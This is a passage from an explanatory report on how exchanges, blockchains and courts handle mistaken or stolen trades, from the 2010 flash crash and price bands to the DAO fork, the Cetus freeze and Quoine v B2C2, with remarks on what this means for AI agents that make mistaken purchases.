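Other critics worried more about the next crash. If exchanges rescue people who sell shares for a cent, traders have little reason to take the trouble to avoid such sales. David Merkel, a financial blogger, argued that traders should program their systems not to do stupid things, and that Nasdaq had now taught them to expect a second chance. Another blogger, Kid Dynamite, sided with buyers who had already resold their cheap shares and, like firm B in the earlier example, now owed shares they no longer had. The blogger warned that if such buyers stayed away in the next panic, prices would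 remain low.

The economist Donald Marron quoted both of them in a May 2010 article in The Christian Science Monitor, *Why Nasdaq and NYSE should only cancel 90 percent of 'erroneous' trades*. As a compromise, he suggested that exchanges cancel 90% of each mistaken trade and let the rest stand. A trader who had sold 100,000 Accenture shares for $1 each would get 90,000 back, and the buyer would keep 10,000 as a reward for having been willing to buy. Marron compared this to health insurance, where patients often have to pay part of each bill because people use care more freely when it costs them nothing.

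Whether losing 10% is enough to make the seller careful depends on how much precautions cost. Suppose a trading firm has a 2% chance each year of making an error that would lose it $1 million. For $5,000 a year, it can add a check that cuts the chance to 1%. On average, the check prevents one $1 million loss every hundred years, so it saves $10,000 a year, twice its cost.

If the exchange reverses part of any loss, the check saves the firm only its share of the remainder.

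| Part of the loss reversed | Average yearly saving to the firm | Worth paying $5,000? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | Yes |
| 50% | $5,000 | Breaks even |
| 90% | $1,000 | No |
| All | $0 | No |

The check is worth its cost only if the exchange reverses no more than half the loss, so this firm would skip it under Marron's proposal of 90% relief. A check that cost $800 would still be worthwhile. Marron's proposal therefore preserves the cheapest precautions and discourages the rest. Marron didn't claim to have calculated the right percentage, and no single percentage would suit every firm.

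A fixed fee gives the firm even less reason to run this check, unless the fee is very large. CME Group's $1,000 fee would add only $10 a year to the check's value, because the check saves the firm the fee only one year in a hundred. If the exchange reversed the whole loss, it would have to charge $500,000 per error for the check to be worth its cost.

The calculation assumes that the firm knows the odds and can count on relief. If a firm cares only about its average loss, an even chance of recovering all its money gives it the same reason to pay for the check as a certainty of recovering half. Uncertainty about cancellation can therefore make sellers more careful while deterring buyers. An exchange that wants both careful sellers and willing buyers would do better to commit to letting most trades stand, as a wide no-bust range does, than to commit to reversing mistakes.

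Marron's plan also leaves buyers with much of the risk that Kid Dynamite described. Suppose the Accenture shares were really worth $40, and the buyer had resold all 100,000 at $30 before the exchange acted. She would keep 10,000 of her cheap shares and have to buy 90,000 more at $40 to deliver what she sold, losing $610,000 overall. That is less than the $1 million she would lose if the exchange cancelled her whole purchase, but she still loses money even though her buying helped to stop a crash.

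### When the loser did nothing wrong

The person who loses money is often not the person who could have prevented the error, though the case for making sellers pay assumes they are the same. When the customer's orders looped in 2003, the false prices could have triggered other people's stop orders. Making those people bear 10% of their losses, or all of their losses, would have given the customer no further reason to test its software.

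The same is true of many small investors on 6 May. A saver with 100 shares worth $50 each might have left a stop-loss order at $45. Once triggered, the order becomes a market order and executes against a stub quote, selling all 100 shares for a total of $1. Full cancellation returns the shares, worth about $5,000. Under Marron's plan the saver loses about $500, although the mutual fund's program and the lack of buyers did much more than the saver to push down the price.

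Merkel's argument still has some force, because the saver could have set a minimum price, such as $40. But in a genuine collapse, that order might have gone unfilled when selling at $35 would have been better than not selling. An investor can reasonably choose a stop-loss order without a minimum, and few would have known that stub quotes existed.

An exchange could protect such bystanders in full and make whoever caused the error pay, as CME Group's liability rule tries to do. That works when one firm has plainly entered a bad order, but it would have been hard to apply on 6 May. The mutual fund had sold its futures deliberately, on another exchange, and some shares fell to a cent after other firms made hundreds of separate decisions to stop buying.

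## From cancelling trades to preventing them, 2010–2026

In the summer of 2010, US stock exchanges rewrote the rules that had let them choose the 60% line on 6 May. The new rules, which the SEC approved in September, set the line in advance for most large events, so traders could know where it would be. From 2013 the exchanges also blocked trades at extreme prices. In October 2022 they gave up most of their power to cancel trades made during normal hours.

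### The rules of September 2010

Under the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010), exchange staff first count the securities that had possibly mistaken trades within a period of five minutes or less. The threshold depends on that number.

If the error affects fewer than five securities, the 2009 method still applies. The reference price is usually the last price, and the threshold is 10%, 5% or 3%. Staff may also consider other circumstances, such as company news or a recent stock split.

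If the error affects between five and nineteen securities, the threshold is 10%, and the exchanges must cancel every trade at or beyond it. For twenty or more, the threshold is 30%. In these largest events, the last price may already reflect the collapse, so the exchanges can agree to use prices from a time before it began, as they did with 2:40 p.m. on 6 May.

Here is what happens to a mistaken sale at $30 of a share that had just traded at $40, a drop of 25%.

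| Securities affected | Threshold | Sales the exchanges can cancel | The sale at $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 5% | $38 or less | Normally void |
| 5 to 19 | 10% | $36 or less | Void |
| 20 or more | 30% | $28 or less | Stands |

Whether a purchase stands therefore depends on how many other securities had erroneous trades in the same few minutes, which the buyer may not know. The Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds, pointed out that a trader who wanted a purchase to stand could exploit this by causing an error in one more security to push the whole event into the 30% category. The SEC replied that it would pursue manipulation and watch for it during the rules' trial period.

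The threshold is higher because the SEC regarded cancellation as an extreme step, suitable only where the price was so far from the market that both parties should have suspected a mistake. A 10% drop in one share while everything else is calm looks like a mistake, but the same drop in hundreds of shares at once may be a genuine fall.

In small cases, the firm that made the mistake has 30 minutes to request a review. In larger events, the exchanges start the review themselves, generally acting within 30 minutes of detecting the problem. Under the rules that Cboe BZX Exchange (2022) filed with the SEC, the losing side then has 30 minutes to appeal. A panel of the exchange's chief regulatory officer and two representatives of other member firms hears the appeal, usually the same day. It charges $500 if it upholds the original decision. The panel can restore a trade that an official has voided,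 so a cancellation may not be final for several hours. Nobody can appeal when several exchanges have ruled together, because so many trades may be involved that the outcome has to be final immediately.

In 2010 the exchanges lost some of their discretion over cancelling trades. They could no longer choose a higher threshold in an event affecting five or more securities, as they had on 6 May. They could no longer cite "extraordinary market conditions" as a reason to depart from the thresholds, and could cite a computer failure only if it was in an exchange's own system, not a trader's.

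The exchanges kept some choice over the reference price and the length of the period to review. The fund manager BlackRock complained that this could leave the process as arbitrary as before. BATS, one of the exchanges, conceded that the rules left some uncertainty, but argued that the last price is sometimes the wrong reference. Choosing the percentage had caused the delay on 6 May, so fixing it in the rules removed the main known source of doubt.

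A 30% line also halves the jump in the earlier example of a $50 share. A buyer just inside the line keeps a gain of about $15 a share, compared with about $30 under the 60% line. But people who bought at 40% or 50% below the reference price kept their shares in May 2010, and would lose them under the new rule.

### From pauses to price bands

In June 2010, the exchanges had also begun pausing trading in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. A few trades could still go through before every exchange had stopped, so the September rules covered those too. If a $40 share triggered a pause at $36, the exchanges would cancel any such sale at $34.20 (5% below $36) or less.

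This kind of pause starts only after a bad trade. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011) reported that apparently mistaken trades had halted trading in Intel, Citigroup and Cisco, among others. One person's error could stop everyone else from trading a stock, and somebody still had to decide whether to cancel the mistaken trade.

GETCO, a large trading firm, had urged the SEC to copy the price limits used in futures markets, which it said would virtually eliminate clearly erroneous trades. The exchanges proposed such a system, called limit up–limit down, in April 2011 and began using it in 2013. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) summarises how it works.

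During the trading day, computers calculate each share's average price over the previous five minutes and set a band around it, with a width that varies between shares. If the average is $50 and the band is 10%, nobody can trade the share below $45 or above $55. A market order to sell therefore does not execute against a stub quote of one cent, even if that is the best offer to buy.

Sellers can still offer shares at $45. If those offers remain after 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes to give buyers time to return. Otherwise trading continues, and the band moves with the average. A genuine fall can therefore continue, but in steps.

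Blocking the trade avoids the problem of firms A, B and C, because B never receives the units and so can't resell them to C or sell something else as a hedge. But a seller who really does want to sell at $40 has to wait.

### The argument for blocking trades

The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee's *Breaking Bad Trades* (2013) made the general case for prevention. The committee was an independent group, mostly of academics, sponsored by the American Enterprise Institute. Like earlier critics of cancellation, it worried that cancelling trades would break hedges and keep buyers away in a panic. It therefore wanted bands for all financial instruments on every trading platform, with limits set in advance.

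It acknowledged that price bands have drawbacks. If an instrument rarely trades, its reference price may be out of date, and the band will then block sound trades. Someone who needs to trade two instruments together may complete one trade and find the other blocked. Bands also make prices respond more slowly to news. A wider band reduces this delay but lets more mistakes through.

The committee's answer was to let traders waive the bands and accept the consequences. This would help a person who has a good reason to trade at an unusual price. But a faulty program could send the waiver along with the mistaken order, particularly if the firm had made the waiver the default to avoid delays.

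The first drawback matters most outside financial markets. Shares in a large company trade so often that a five-minute average is a good guide to their value. An AI agent that rents an office or books a builder has no such average. A hub could use prices from similar deals, but it would need wide price bands to avoid blocking sound deals, and many mistakes would fall within those bands.

The exchanges had decided on the flash-crash trades by the next day, so the committee was wrong to say that the trades remained in doubt for weeks before the authorities cancelled most of them. Bloomberg Law cites an official report of 18 May, twelve days after the crash, that gave a total of 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities. The rule for cancelling trades in future crashes remained unsettled for months.

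### Knight Capital and Goldman Sachs

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The trades involved roughly 150 stocks, so the 30% threshold applied. Most prices did not move that far, so the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight lost more than $400 million, which nearly destroyed the firm.

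Knight had written to the SEC in 2010 to oppose numerical thresholds and support an approach based on principles, particularly for rarely traded stocks. It had also wanted exchanges to adjust prices instead of cancelling trades. Officials with more discretion might have given Knight some relief in 2012, but thousands of traders who had dealt with it at ordinary prices would then have lost trades they had no reason to doubt.

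In August 2013, a faulty program at Goldman Sachs caused a large volume of options trades at prices far from those of earlier trades. According to the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, the International Securities Exchange, an options market, this time used its discretion to reverse them. The 2010 rules for stocks did not cover options. Wall Street's trade association had told the SEC in 2010 that the options exchanges needed to make their rules consistent.

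Both firms had faulty software, but only Goldman got its trades reversed. The cases differed in discretion and in price. Goldman's trades were at prices that should have made its counterparties suspicious, while most of Knight's were not. It makes sense to treat the two groups of counterparties differently. But the result is perverse as an incentive to test software carefully, because a firm is more likely to get relief if its software trades at absurd prices than at plausible ones.

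Price bands also miss errors in quantity. A band on options might have blocked Goldman's orders, but it would have let most of Knight's through, because Knight's main error was how much it traded. An AI agent that books 500 hotel rooms at the normal rate when its owner wanted five would pass any price check. Stopping this kind of error takes a limit on quantity or spending.

In November 2010, the SEC had already required brokers to have controls to catch orders that appeared mistaken, and Bloomberg Law gave July 2011 as the deadline for complying. Knight's failure came a year after that. A legal duty to be careful and the prospect of bearing the whole loss did not prevent it. One failure doesn't show how many others they prevented, but it suggests that a hub can't rely on them alone.

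Exchanges can also fine firms for weak safeguards. In June 2010 Nasdaq disclosed settlements with 20 firms whose systems and procedures it considered too weak to prevent mistaken orders and frivolous requests for cancellation. Each paid $10,000 and agreed to revise its procedures. Unlike a fee per error, a fine for missing safeguards applies even in a year without errors. In the earlier example, the extra check costs the firm $5,000 a year. A $10,000 fine would make the check worthwhile if inspections came at least every two years, even if the exchange reversed all the firm's losses.

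### When a permitted trade could still be cancelled

For almost a decade, US exchanges could cancel trades that their own price bands had allowed. A 10% band on a $60 share allowed trades down to $54, but the cancellation threshold for a share over $50 was only 3%, or $58.20. If someone bought 10,000 shares at $55, the seller could still ask the exchange to void the trade, and the buyer might lose a $50,000 gain.

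The mismatch became more worrying on 24 August 2015, when US share prices fell sharply at the opening. Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan ‘Clearly Erroneous’ Revamp* (2016) quotes Bryan Harkins, an executive at Bats (formerly BATS), as saying that the bands triggered 1,529 trading halts that day. About 83% of them affected exchange-traded funds. Liquidity providers price such a fund from the shares it holds and often hedge by trading those shares, so they struggle to offer to buy the fund while trading in some of those shares is paused. This is probably the kind of problem the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee had feared from bands on related instruments.

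Reggie Browne, who ran fund trading at the broker Cantor Fitzgerald, told the publication that people had been unsure how the exchanges would apply their cancellation rules in such an event. The exchanges later clarified those rules. Browne said that he could now commit money in the most volatile markets without fearing that his trades would be cancelled.

In 2016 the main exchange groups planned to drop the cancellation rules whenever bands were in effect. They also wanted to extend the bands to the periods of the day when shares traded without them, reduce the number of pauses and agree on a standard way to reopen trading.

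Harkins offered some evidence that the market had already improved. On 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union, the bands triggered only 68 halts. But the two days are hard to compare because the shocks were different, and fewer halts don't prove that liquidity providers stayed because they trusted the rules. Browne's statement is more direct evidence, since it concerns his own decisions, though he had an interest in rules that protected his trades. His statement and the interviews after the flash crash are reasonable evidence that fear of cancellation keeps some buyers away, but they don't show how many.

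The change to the cancellation rules took another six years. The exchanges first narrowed some of the extra-wide bands near the start and end of the day, and the SEC made the bands permanent in 2019. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) then approved Cboe BZX Exchange's proposal that trades inside the bands should normally stand. The rule took effect on 1 October 2022, and the other exchanges were to adopt matching rules.

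It was still in place in 2026. The Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026), a notice dated 9 July, describes its rule as harmonised with those of other US stock exchanges. During regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., an exchange can review a trade only if one of these exceptions applies:

- The bands do not cover the security, as with some warrants.
- The bands were unavailable, or a fault at the exchange let a trade happen outside them.
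- The trade took place after the share's main exchange had ordered a halt.
- The reference price was clearly wrong, either after an event such as a stock split or new listing, or because trading resumed after a pause without an auction.

The buyer at $55 can now resell immediately, and the seller has no remedy, even if the sale was a typing error. For trades inside the bands, the exchanges have in effect eliminated the reversal window, so whoever makes a mistake bears its cost.

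In a notice that the SEC published in June 2026, the exchanges said they believed limit up–limit down (LULD) had reduced the harm from sudden price moves and erroneous trades. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to change the width of the bands. Both judgements come from the people who run the system, and neither gives the number of sound trades that the bands delayed.

### When the reference price is wrong

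In June 2010 a mistake gave several brokers ten times the correct number of a US Bancorp preferred share. For three days people traded the shares at about $80, although they were worth about $800. No price threshold would have caught this, because each trade was close in price to the last one.

The New York Stock Exchange halted trading when the mistake came to light. According to Bloomberg Law, the exchange announced on 23 July that the trades would stand, because its rules generally required it to act within 30 minutes and, at the latest, by the next morning. Four days later it reinterpreted the rule and said it would void them all. The trades remained in doubt for almost six weeks, and anyone who relied on the first announcement was wrong.

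In 2014 the exchanges wrote a rule for such cases (Federal Register, 2014). If everyone has traded on the same badly mistaken information about a share, an exchange must void the trades before the next day's trading begins, or before trading resumes if it has halted the share. It cannot void a trade that has reached its settlement date. The exchanges used US Bancorp as their example, although US shares then normally settled in three business days. The limit would have prevented the cancellation of July 2010.

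Bands can make this sort of mistake harder to correct. Cboe BZX Exchange gives the example of a company that replaces every ten shares with one. The old shares closed at $5, so the new ones should be worth $50. If trading opens at $5 because traders have overlooked the change, the computers set a band from $4.50 to $5.50. The band blocks trades at the correct price, so the shares can trade only near the wrong one. Under the 2022 rule, an exchange officer can set the reference price to $50 and cancel the trades at $5.

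A band can also be set around the wrong price when trading restarts after a pause. In another of the exchange's examples, a large order to buy drives a $20 share up to the top of its band at $22, and trading pauses. The order is then withdrawn, leaving only old offers to buy at $10 and to sell at $90. The computers take the midpoint, $50, and allow trades only between $45 and $55. The 2022 rule lets the exchange measure trades against $22 instead and cancel those that were too far from it.

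On 24 January 2023, less than four months after the new rules took effect, the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold opening auctions in many shares. An opening auction gathers the orders that have built up overnight and finds a single price at which to trade them. Without it, orders can trade against whatever few offers are available. The auction also normally provides the first reference price for the price bands, so its failure weakened their protection against bad prices.

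The exchange voided trades in hundreds of securities. Only the exchange could have prevented the error, so no trader would have been liable under a rule like CME Group's. The exchange also had a conflict of interest, because it was deciding which trades to cancel after its own mistake. Explicit exceptions limit that conflict, because traders then know in advance which trades the exchange may void after such a mistake.

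But they don't protect anyone who has already acted on a voided trade. Katten published Gary DeWaal's comments on the failure. He had raised this problem in 2010, when he wrote to the SEC as a lawyer for the broker Newedge. He supported no-bust ranges and adjusting prices instead of cancelling trades. A price adjustment in 2023 would have left traders' later positions matched, but the exchange would first have had to work out a fair opening price for each share.

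### Trading through the night

Outside regular trading hours, the exchanges still rely on cancellation. Cboe BZX Exchange doubles its thresholds for errors affecting fewer than five securities to 20%, 10% and 6% during those hours, because there are fewer traders and prices fluctuate more.

This matters more as trading hours grow. The SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) lets Nasdaq run trading 23 hours a day, five days a week. Nasdaq plans to apply its cancellation rules during the new night session.

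The exchanges also expect to introduce night-time price bands, which the SEC approved in August, on 6 December 2026. From 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., the bands will block trades more than 20% below the lower of the official close and the last trade price as of 7:45 p.m., or more than 20% above the higher of the two. For a share that closed at $50 and last traded at $54, the band would run from $40 to $64.80. Low-priced shares will get a wider band, which for most of them will be at least $3 on either side.

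These bands stay fixed all night, unlike the daytime ones, which follow the five-minute average. Trading does not pause automatically when a price reaches the limit, but the share's main exchange can order a halt that lasts until the night session ends. The exchanges call this a first phase and plan to use its data to design permanent rules.

For now, the old mismatch between price bands and cancellation thresholds may return in overnight trading. If Nasdaq applies the same thresholds at night as Cboe BZX does outside regular hours, the threshold for a $50 share will be 10%, or $45. A purchase at $42 will be within the price band but could still be cancelled, so the buyer will have to decide whether to hedge or resell before knowing if the trade will stand.

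## Reversals on cryptocurrency exchanges and blockchains, 2016–2025

In June 2016 someone drained more than $60 million from an investment fund on Ethereum, a network where no exchange official could cancel the transactions. Its users argued for a month about whether to return the money, then split into two networks. Less than a year later, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore cancelled trades made at about 250 times the market price. The courts ruled that the exchange had no right to cancel them.

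### The DAO

A blockchain is a ledger with no central operator. Many computers hold identical copies of it. On Ethereum in 2016, participants called miners added transactions in batches called blocks, and each computer's software checked that the blocks followed the shared rules. The ledger records balances of a currency, ether, and holds programs that can receive ether and pay it out.

The DAO was an investment fund made up entirely of such programs. Members bought tokens with ether and could vote on investments. By the end of May 2016 the fund had raised over $150 million, according to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. A day before it opened for business, researchers identified critical flaws in its software.

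A member could leave by splitting off their share into a new fund, called a child DAO. On 17 June an attacker requested a split that triggered another split before the first had finished, and so on. *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), by Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, explains that this collected ether many times in a single transaction. For example, someone with a share of 100 ether who repeated the request 20 times could leave with 2,000. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund.

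But the attacker couldn't spend the ether yet, because The DAO's rules held ether in a child DAO for about 27 days as a precaution against rapid withdrawals (SiliconANGLE, 2016). This delay gave Ethereum's users time to reverse the transfer, although nobody had designed it for that purpose. With no sale possible during the delay, there was no equivalent of firm C in the earlier example.

Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to move about 8.1 million ether into their own child DAOs before anyone could steal it. They could have pursued the attacker's share the same way, but the attacker could also have pursued theirs. BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”* points out that the two sides could have gone on splitting DAOs forever, leaving ownership of the money unsettled. One proposal was for miners to ignore the attacker's transactions so that the friendly hackers could recover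 the ether.

### A fork in the ledger

Users disagreed about how to fix the problem, and *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) reports that they even disagreed about whether there was one. The winning proposal was a hard fork, a change to the ledger's rules that applies only to those who install it. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) set out the plan on the blog of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development. At block 1,920,000, the new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs to a recovery program. Members could then exchange every 100 DAO tokens for one ether.

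Wilcke wrote that no single body, including the foundation, could decide whether to fork. A vote among ether holders would determine whether one of the main versions of the software adopted the fork by default. Support stood at 87% at the last count, according to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that the fork moved about 12 million ether on 20 July and that roughly 85% of miners followed it.

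The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork* specifies only a transfer of ether from a list of accounts, so the theft and all the sound transactions that followed it remain in the ledger. The fork was therefore closer to a compensating action than to a rollback, except that it took the ether without the account holders' permission. Fortune (2016) called it a full rollback of the malicious transactions, but a true rollback to 17 June would have erased almost five weeks of everyone's transactions.

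Some users objected that the fork broke the promise that nobody could alter the ledger. They kept the original chain running, and it became known as Ethereum Classic. The fork's transfer never happened on that chain, so the attacker kept the ether there. The foundation put its resources into the forked chain, but Buterin, in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), accepted that others could use the code to run their own chains.

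Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now had the same amount on both chains. If a woman with 10 ether on each chain paid a shop 10 on the new one, anyone could copy her signed instruction to the old chain, where it would pay the shop her other 10. Buterin warned people who wanted to use the old chain to guard against these "replay attacks".

A transaction on Ethereum was final only as long as most operators refused to run software that undid it, whereas the finality of a bank payment rests on law. Most operators were willing to run such software for a theft of this size, but nobody would organise a worldwide vote over a mistaken payment of $500. Their agreement also bound only the people who joined it, so those who disagreed could keep using a version of the blockchain where the transaction still stood. A seller who disagrees with a stock exchange's decision to cancel a trade doesn't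 have that option.

Members of The DAO who adopted the fork could recover all the ether they had invested, according to the legal site LexBlog. A full refund might make investors careless about faulty software, but this one followed weeks of public argument, so nobody could count on another.

### Freezing first and voting later

The operators of another blockchain, Sui, carried out a similar reversal in about a week. On 22 May 2025 an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as a set of programs on Sui. According to Coinspeaker's *Sui Hack*, the attacker exploited unchecked arithmetic in a third-party code library to record fake deposits and withdraw real tokens.

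Operators called validators approve Sui's transactions. Many of them identified the accounts holding the stolen funds and began ignoring those accounts' transactions, according to a Sui Foundation statement quoted in Digital Money Box's *Sui validators freeze majority of stolen funds in $220M Cetus hack* (2025). This froze $162 million. The other $61 million had already gone to Ethereum, where Sui's validators had no authority. Cetus said it could cover that part from its own reserves and a loan from the foundation, according to CryptoSlate's *Cetus seeks Sui community nod to unlock $162M to make users whole*.

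A freeze stops the thief from passing the money on but doesn't return it to the victims. To return it, the validators voted on a software upgrade under rules the Sui Foundation published. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, the amount of Sui's currency that it and its backers had committed. The foundation's stake did not count, and holders could move their stake to a validator they agreed with during the vote.

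Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote closed after two days. The upgrade let a designated account act as the attacker's two accounts, but only for two transactions specified in advance. The money was to go to a wallet with six keys, two each for Cetus, the foundation and the auditor OtterSec. Any payment to victims needed four of the six keys.

Acting together, the validators had much the same power as a central hub, and they used it sensibly by separating the freeze from the transfer. If they had frozen the wrong account, they could have released it, and its owner would have suffered only a delay. So they could freeze accounts quickly on limited evidence and leave the harder decision about the transfer for later.

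But nobody voted on the freeze. Analytics Insight's *Sui Validators Approve Cetus Recovery Plan to Unlock $162M in Frozen Funds* reported criticism that such a power undermines decentralisation. Validators could use the same power to block any other user's transactions. The rules for the vote on the transfer were also fairly loose. They required more than half the eligible stake to vote, and more votes for than against, so just over a quarter of the stake could have approved the transfer.

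### Two programs and a missing price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main liquidity provider, responsible for about 98% of the liquidity-providing trading there. Its software placed orders on the exchange using prices it read from other exchanges. The software's failure to read those prices led to the dispute in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

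On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update them in its trading software, which stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine had switched off the alert that would have reported the problem. Over the next six days, other traders used up the remaining orders.

Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. To check whether they could repay it, the exchange's software calculated what it would cost to buy the ether back at current prices. As the cheap offers disappeared, that cost rose sharply. The software made margin calls and began buying ether for the two customers at the best price available. Each purchase used up the cheapest offer left, so the next one cost more.

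Eventually the cheapest offers came from B2C2, another liquidity provider. Its program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. If there were too few orders, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it always had a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. It made a profit worth $3.7 million at the time, according to The Block's *Crypto market maker B2C2 wins case against Quoine*.

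One of the two customers, Pulsar, had about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange's software sold about 3,000 bitcoin on its behalf. The software did not check whether the customer owned the bitcoin being sold.

The fallback price resembled the stub quotes of May 2010, which market makers also expected nobody to accept. On the morning after the trades, B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin, and B2C2 sued.

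### Why the cancellation was a breach of contract

Under Quoine's terms, an order was "irreversible" once the exchange had filled it and notified the customer. Quoine argued that this applied only to customers. The court disagreed because the clause made no exception for the exchange.

Quoine also asked the court to read into the contract an unwritten term letting it reverse trades made at abnormal prices because of a technical fault. Under Singapore law, a court can add a term only to fill a gap left because the parties never considered the issue. This contract had no such gap because it already ruled out reversal.

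Finally, Quoine pointed to a risk statement posted on its website a month before the trades, in which it warned that it might cancel a transaction if its system produced an "aberrant value". The court found that the statement had never become part of the contract, because Quoine had not told customers that their terms had changed. In any case, four of the five judges thought the clause covered only prices that the customer had not intended, such as those corrupted by a system failure, whereas B2C2's program had quoted the price that Boonen chose for a nearly empty market.

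Under the ruling, an exchange can still give itself the power to cancel trades, as CME Group and the US stock exchanges do, but it must put the power in its contract and tell its customers. This requirement matters because the exchange may have its own money at stake. The court treated customers' balances as debts that Quoine owed them, much like bank deposits. If the trades had stood, Quoine would have owed B2C2 over 3,000 bitcoin and would probably have struggled to recover them from the two customers.

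However, B2C2 did not get the bitcoin back. Its price had risen so much by the time of the trial judgment that the judge refused to order Quoine to return it, and left the amount of compensation for a later hearing. A hub that breaks its contract by reversing a trade may therefore not have to restore the trade.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Quoine's main defence was that the trades were a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side knows it. If the other side did not know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

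These rules assume that people know what they are agreeing to. Here, two programs made the trades around midnight, and nobody on either side knew until later. Quoine suggested asking what the traders would have thought if they had met on a trading floor. The majority considered this artificial, because the traders had chosen to let programs trade without anyone reviewing the results.

The majority instead asked whether Boonen, the programmer, knew or should have known when he wrote the fallback price into the program that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to profit from that. The trial judge had found that Boonen wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely, but he had not planned to exploit anyone's error and didn't know about Quoine's fault.

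The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The appeal court extended the period to the moment of the trade, as the law firm WongPartnership explains. Otherwise, a trader who discovered an error could leave a program running to profit from it. Boonen's email came the next morning, after that period had ended.

The majority also doubted that there had been a relevant mistake. Both programs had traded at the prices they were supposed to. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but a false assumption about the circumstances of a deal doesn't make it void.

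### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed that Quoine had no contractual power to cancel the trades, but he thought the law of mistake should have let it do so.

Lord Mance argued that the majority's test is almost impossible to meet, because the programmer would have to foresee the particular error or believe that every trade at the fallback price must be a mistake. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of these trades, a question Boonen had answered in his email. In his view, computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and using them doesn't mean accepting whatever they do when they malfunction.

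He also did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, since the same trades could have occurred if a mouse had eaten through a cable. In his view, a series of oversights did not justify a loss of perhaps millions of dollars for one side and a windfall for the other.

The two approaches lead to different results only in some cases:

| Circumstances | Majority | Lord Mance |
|---|---|---|
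| Nobody foresaw the error, but the price was plainly a mistake | Trade stands | Court can reverse it |
| The programmer set the price to exploit such mistakes | Court may reverse it | Court can reverse it |
| The price was odd, but market news could explain it | Trade stands | Trade stands |

Lord Mance would have let courts refuse to reverse a trade if an innocent third party had since bought what changed hands. This exception was relevant because B2C2's program had sold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, so B2C2, like firm B, was exposed to any rise in bitcoin's price. Nobody argued in court that these sales should prevent a reversal, so Lord Mance left them to be considered when calculating compensation.

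His approach gives the fairer result between B2C2 and the two customers, who had done nothing to cause the error. But the majority's approach puts pressure on Quoine, which could have prevented the error by updating a password or leaving an alert switched on.

### From trading programs to AI agents

The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Boonen had chosen a price for an empty market in advance, so the court could examine why he chose it. With an AI agent, there may be no such choice. A company could tell an agent to sell surplus stock at a good price without considering what it should do if every other seller disappeared.

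It is also unclear whether the programmer would be the developer that trained the AI model, the firm that built the agent or the customer who gave it instructions. The majority also considered what the person running the program knew, so a customer who saw her agent exploiting somebody's error and let it continue might lose the gains. The trial judge expected the law to develop, especially for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

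Lord Mance's test is easier to apply to agents because it depends on the deal itself rather than how the software reached it. It works well when the price is 250 times the market rate. But if an agent pays $9,000 for a website that another designer would have built for $4,000, a court could hardly conclude that only a malfunction explains the price.

### Theft and error

Fortune (2016) quoted a letter whose writer claimed to be The DAO's attacker and argued that taking the ether was not theft. The writer said they had studied the code, found that it rewarded splitting with extra ether, and "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether. The majority in the Singapore case reasoned similarly when it let B2C2's trades stand because both programs had worked as intended.

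The cases differ in what the people who gained knew and intended. If the letter was genuine, the attacker found the flaw first and joined the fund to exploit it. Boonen did not know about Quoine's fault and had not set his price to exploit one. The software can't make this distinction by itself. The friendly hackers drained The DAO by the same method as the attacker and took more than twice as much, but they did it to protect the members.

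An error is often harder to reverse than a theft because the person who was paid is honest. Suppose an AI agent orders 5,000 brochures instead of 500, and the printer has already printed them. Refunding the customer would make the printer pay for the agent's mistake. Miners and validators voted by large majorities to take money back from anonymous thieves. They would be much less likely to agree on who should pay for the brochures, and would have no good way to find out what the customer had asked the agent to order.

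## The London Metal Exchange's cancellation of nickel trades, March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled every nickel trade made on the morning of 8 March 2022, after the price had doubled in about five hours. It feared that several of its members would default if the trades stood. Sui's validators were taking back stolen money and Quoine said it was correcting a mistake, but the LME did not claim that the nickel trades involved theft or error, and both buyers and sellers had intended to make them.

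### Selling nickel in advance

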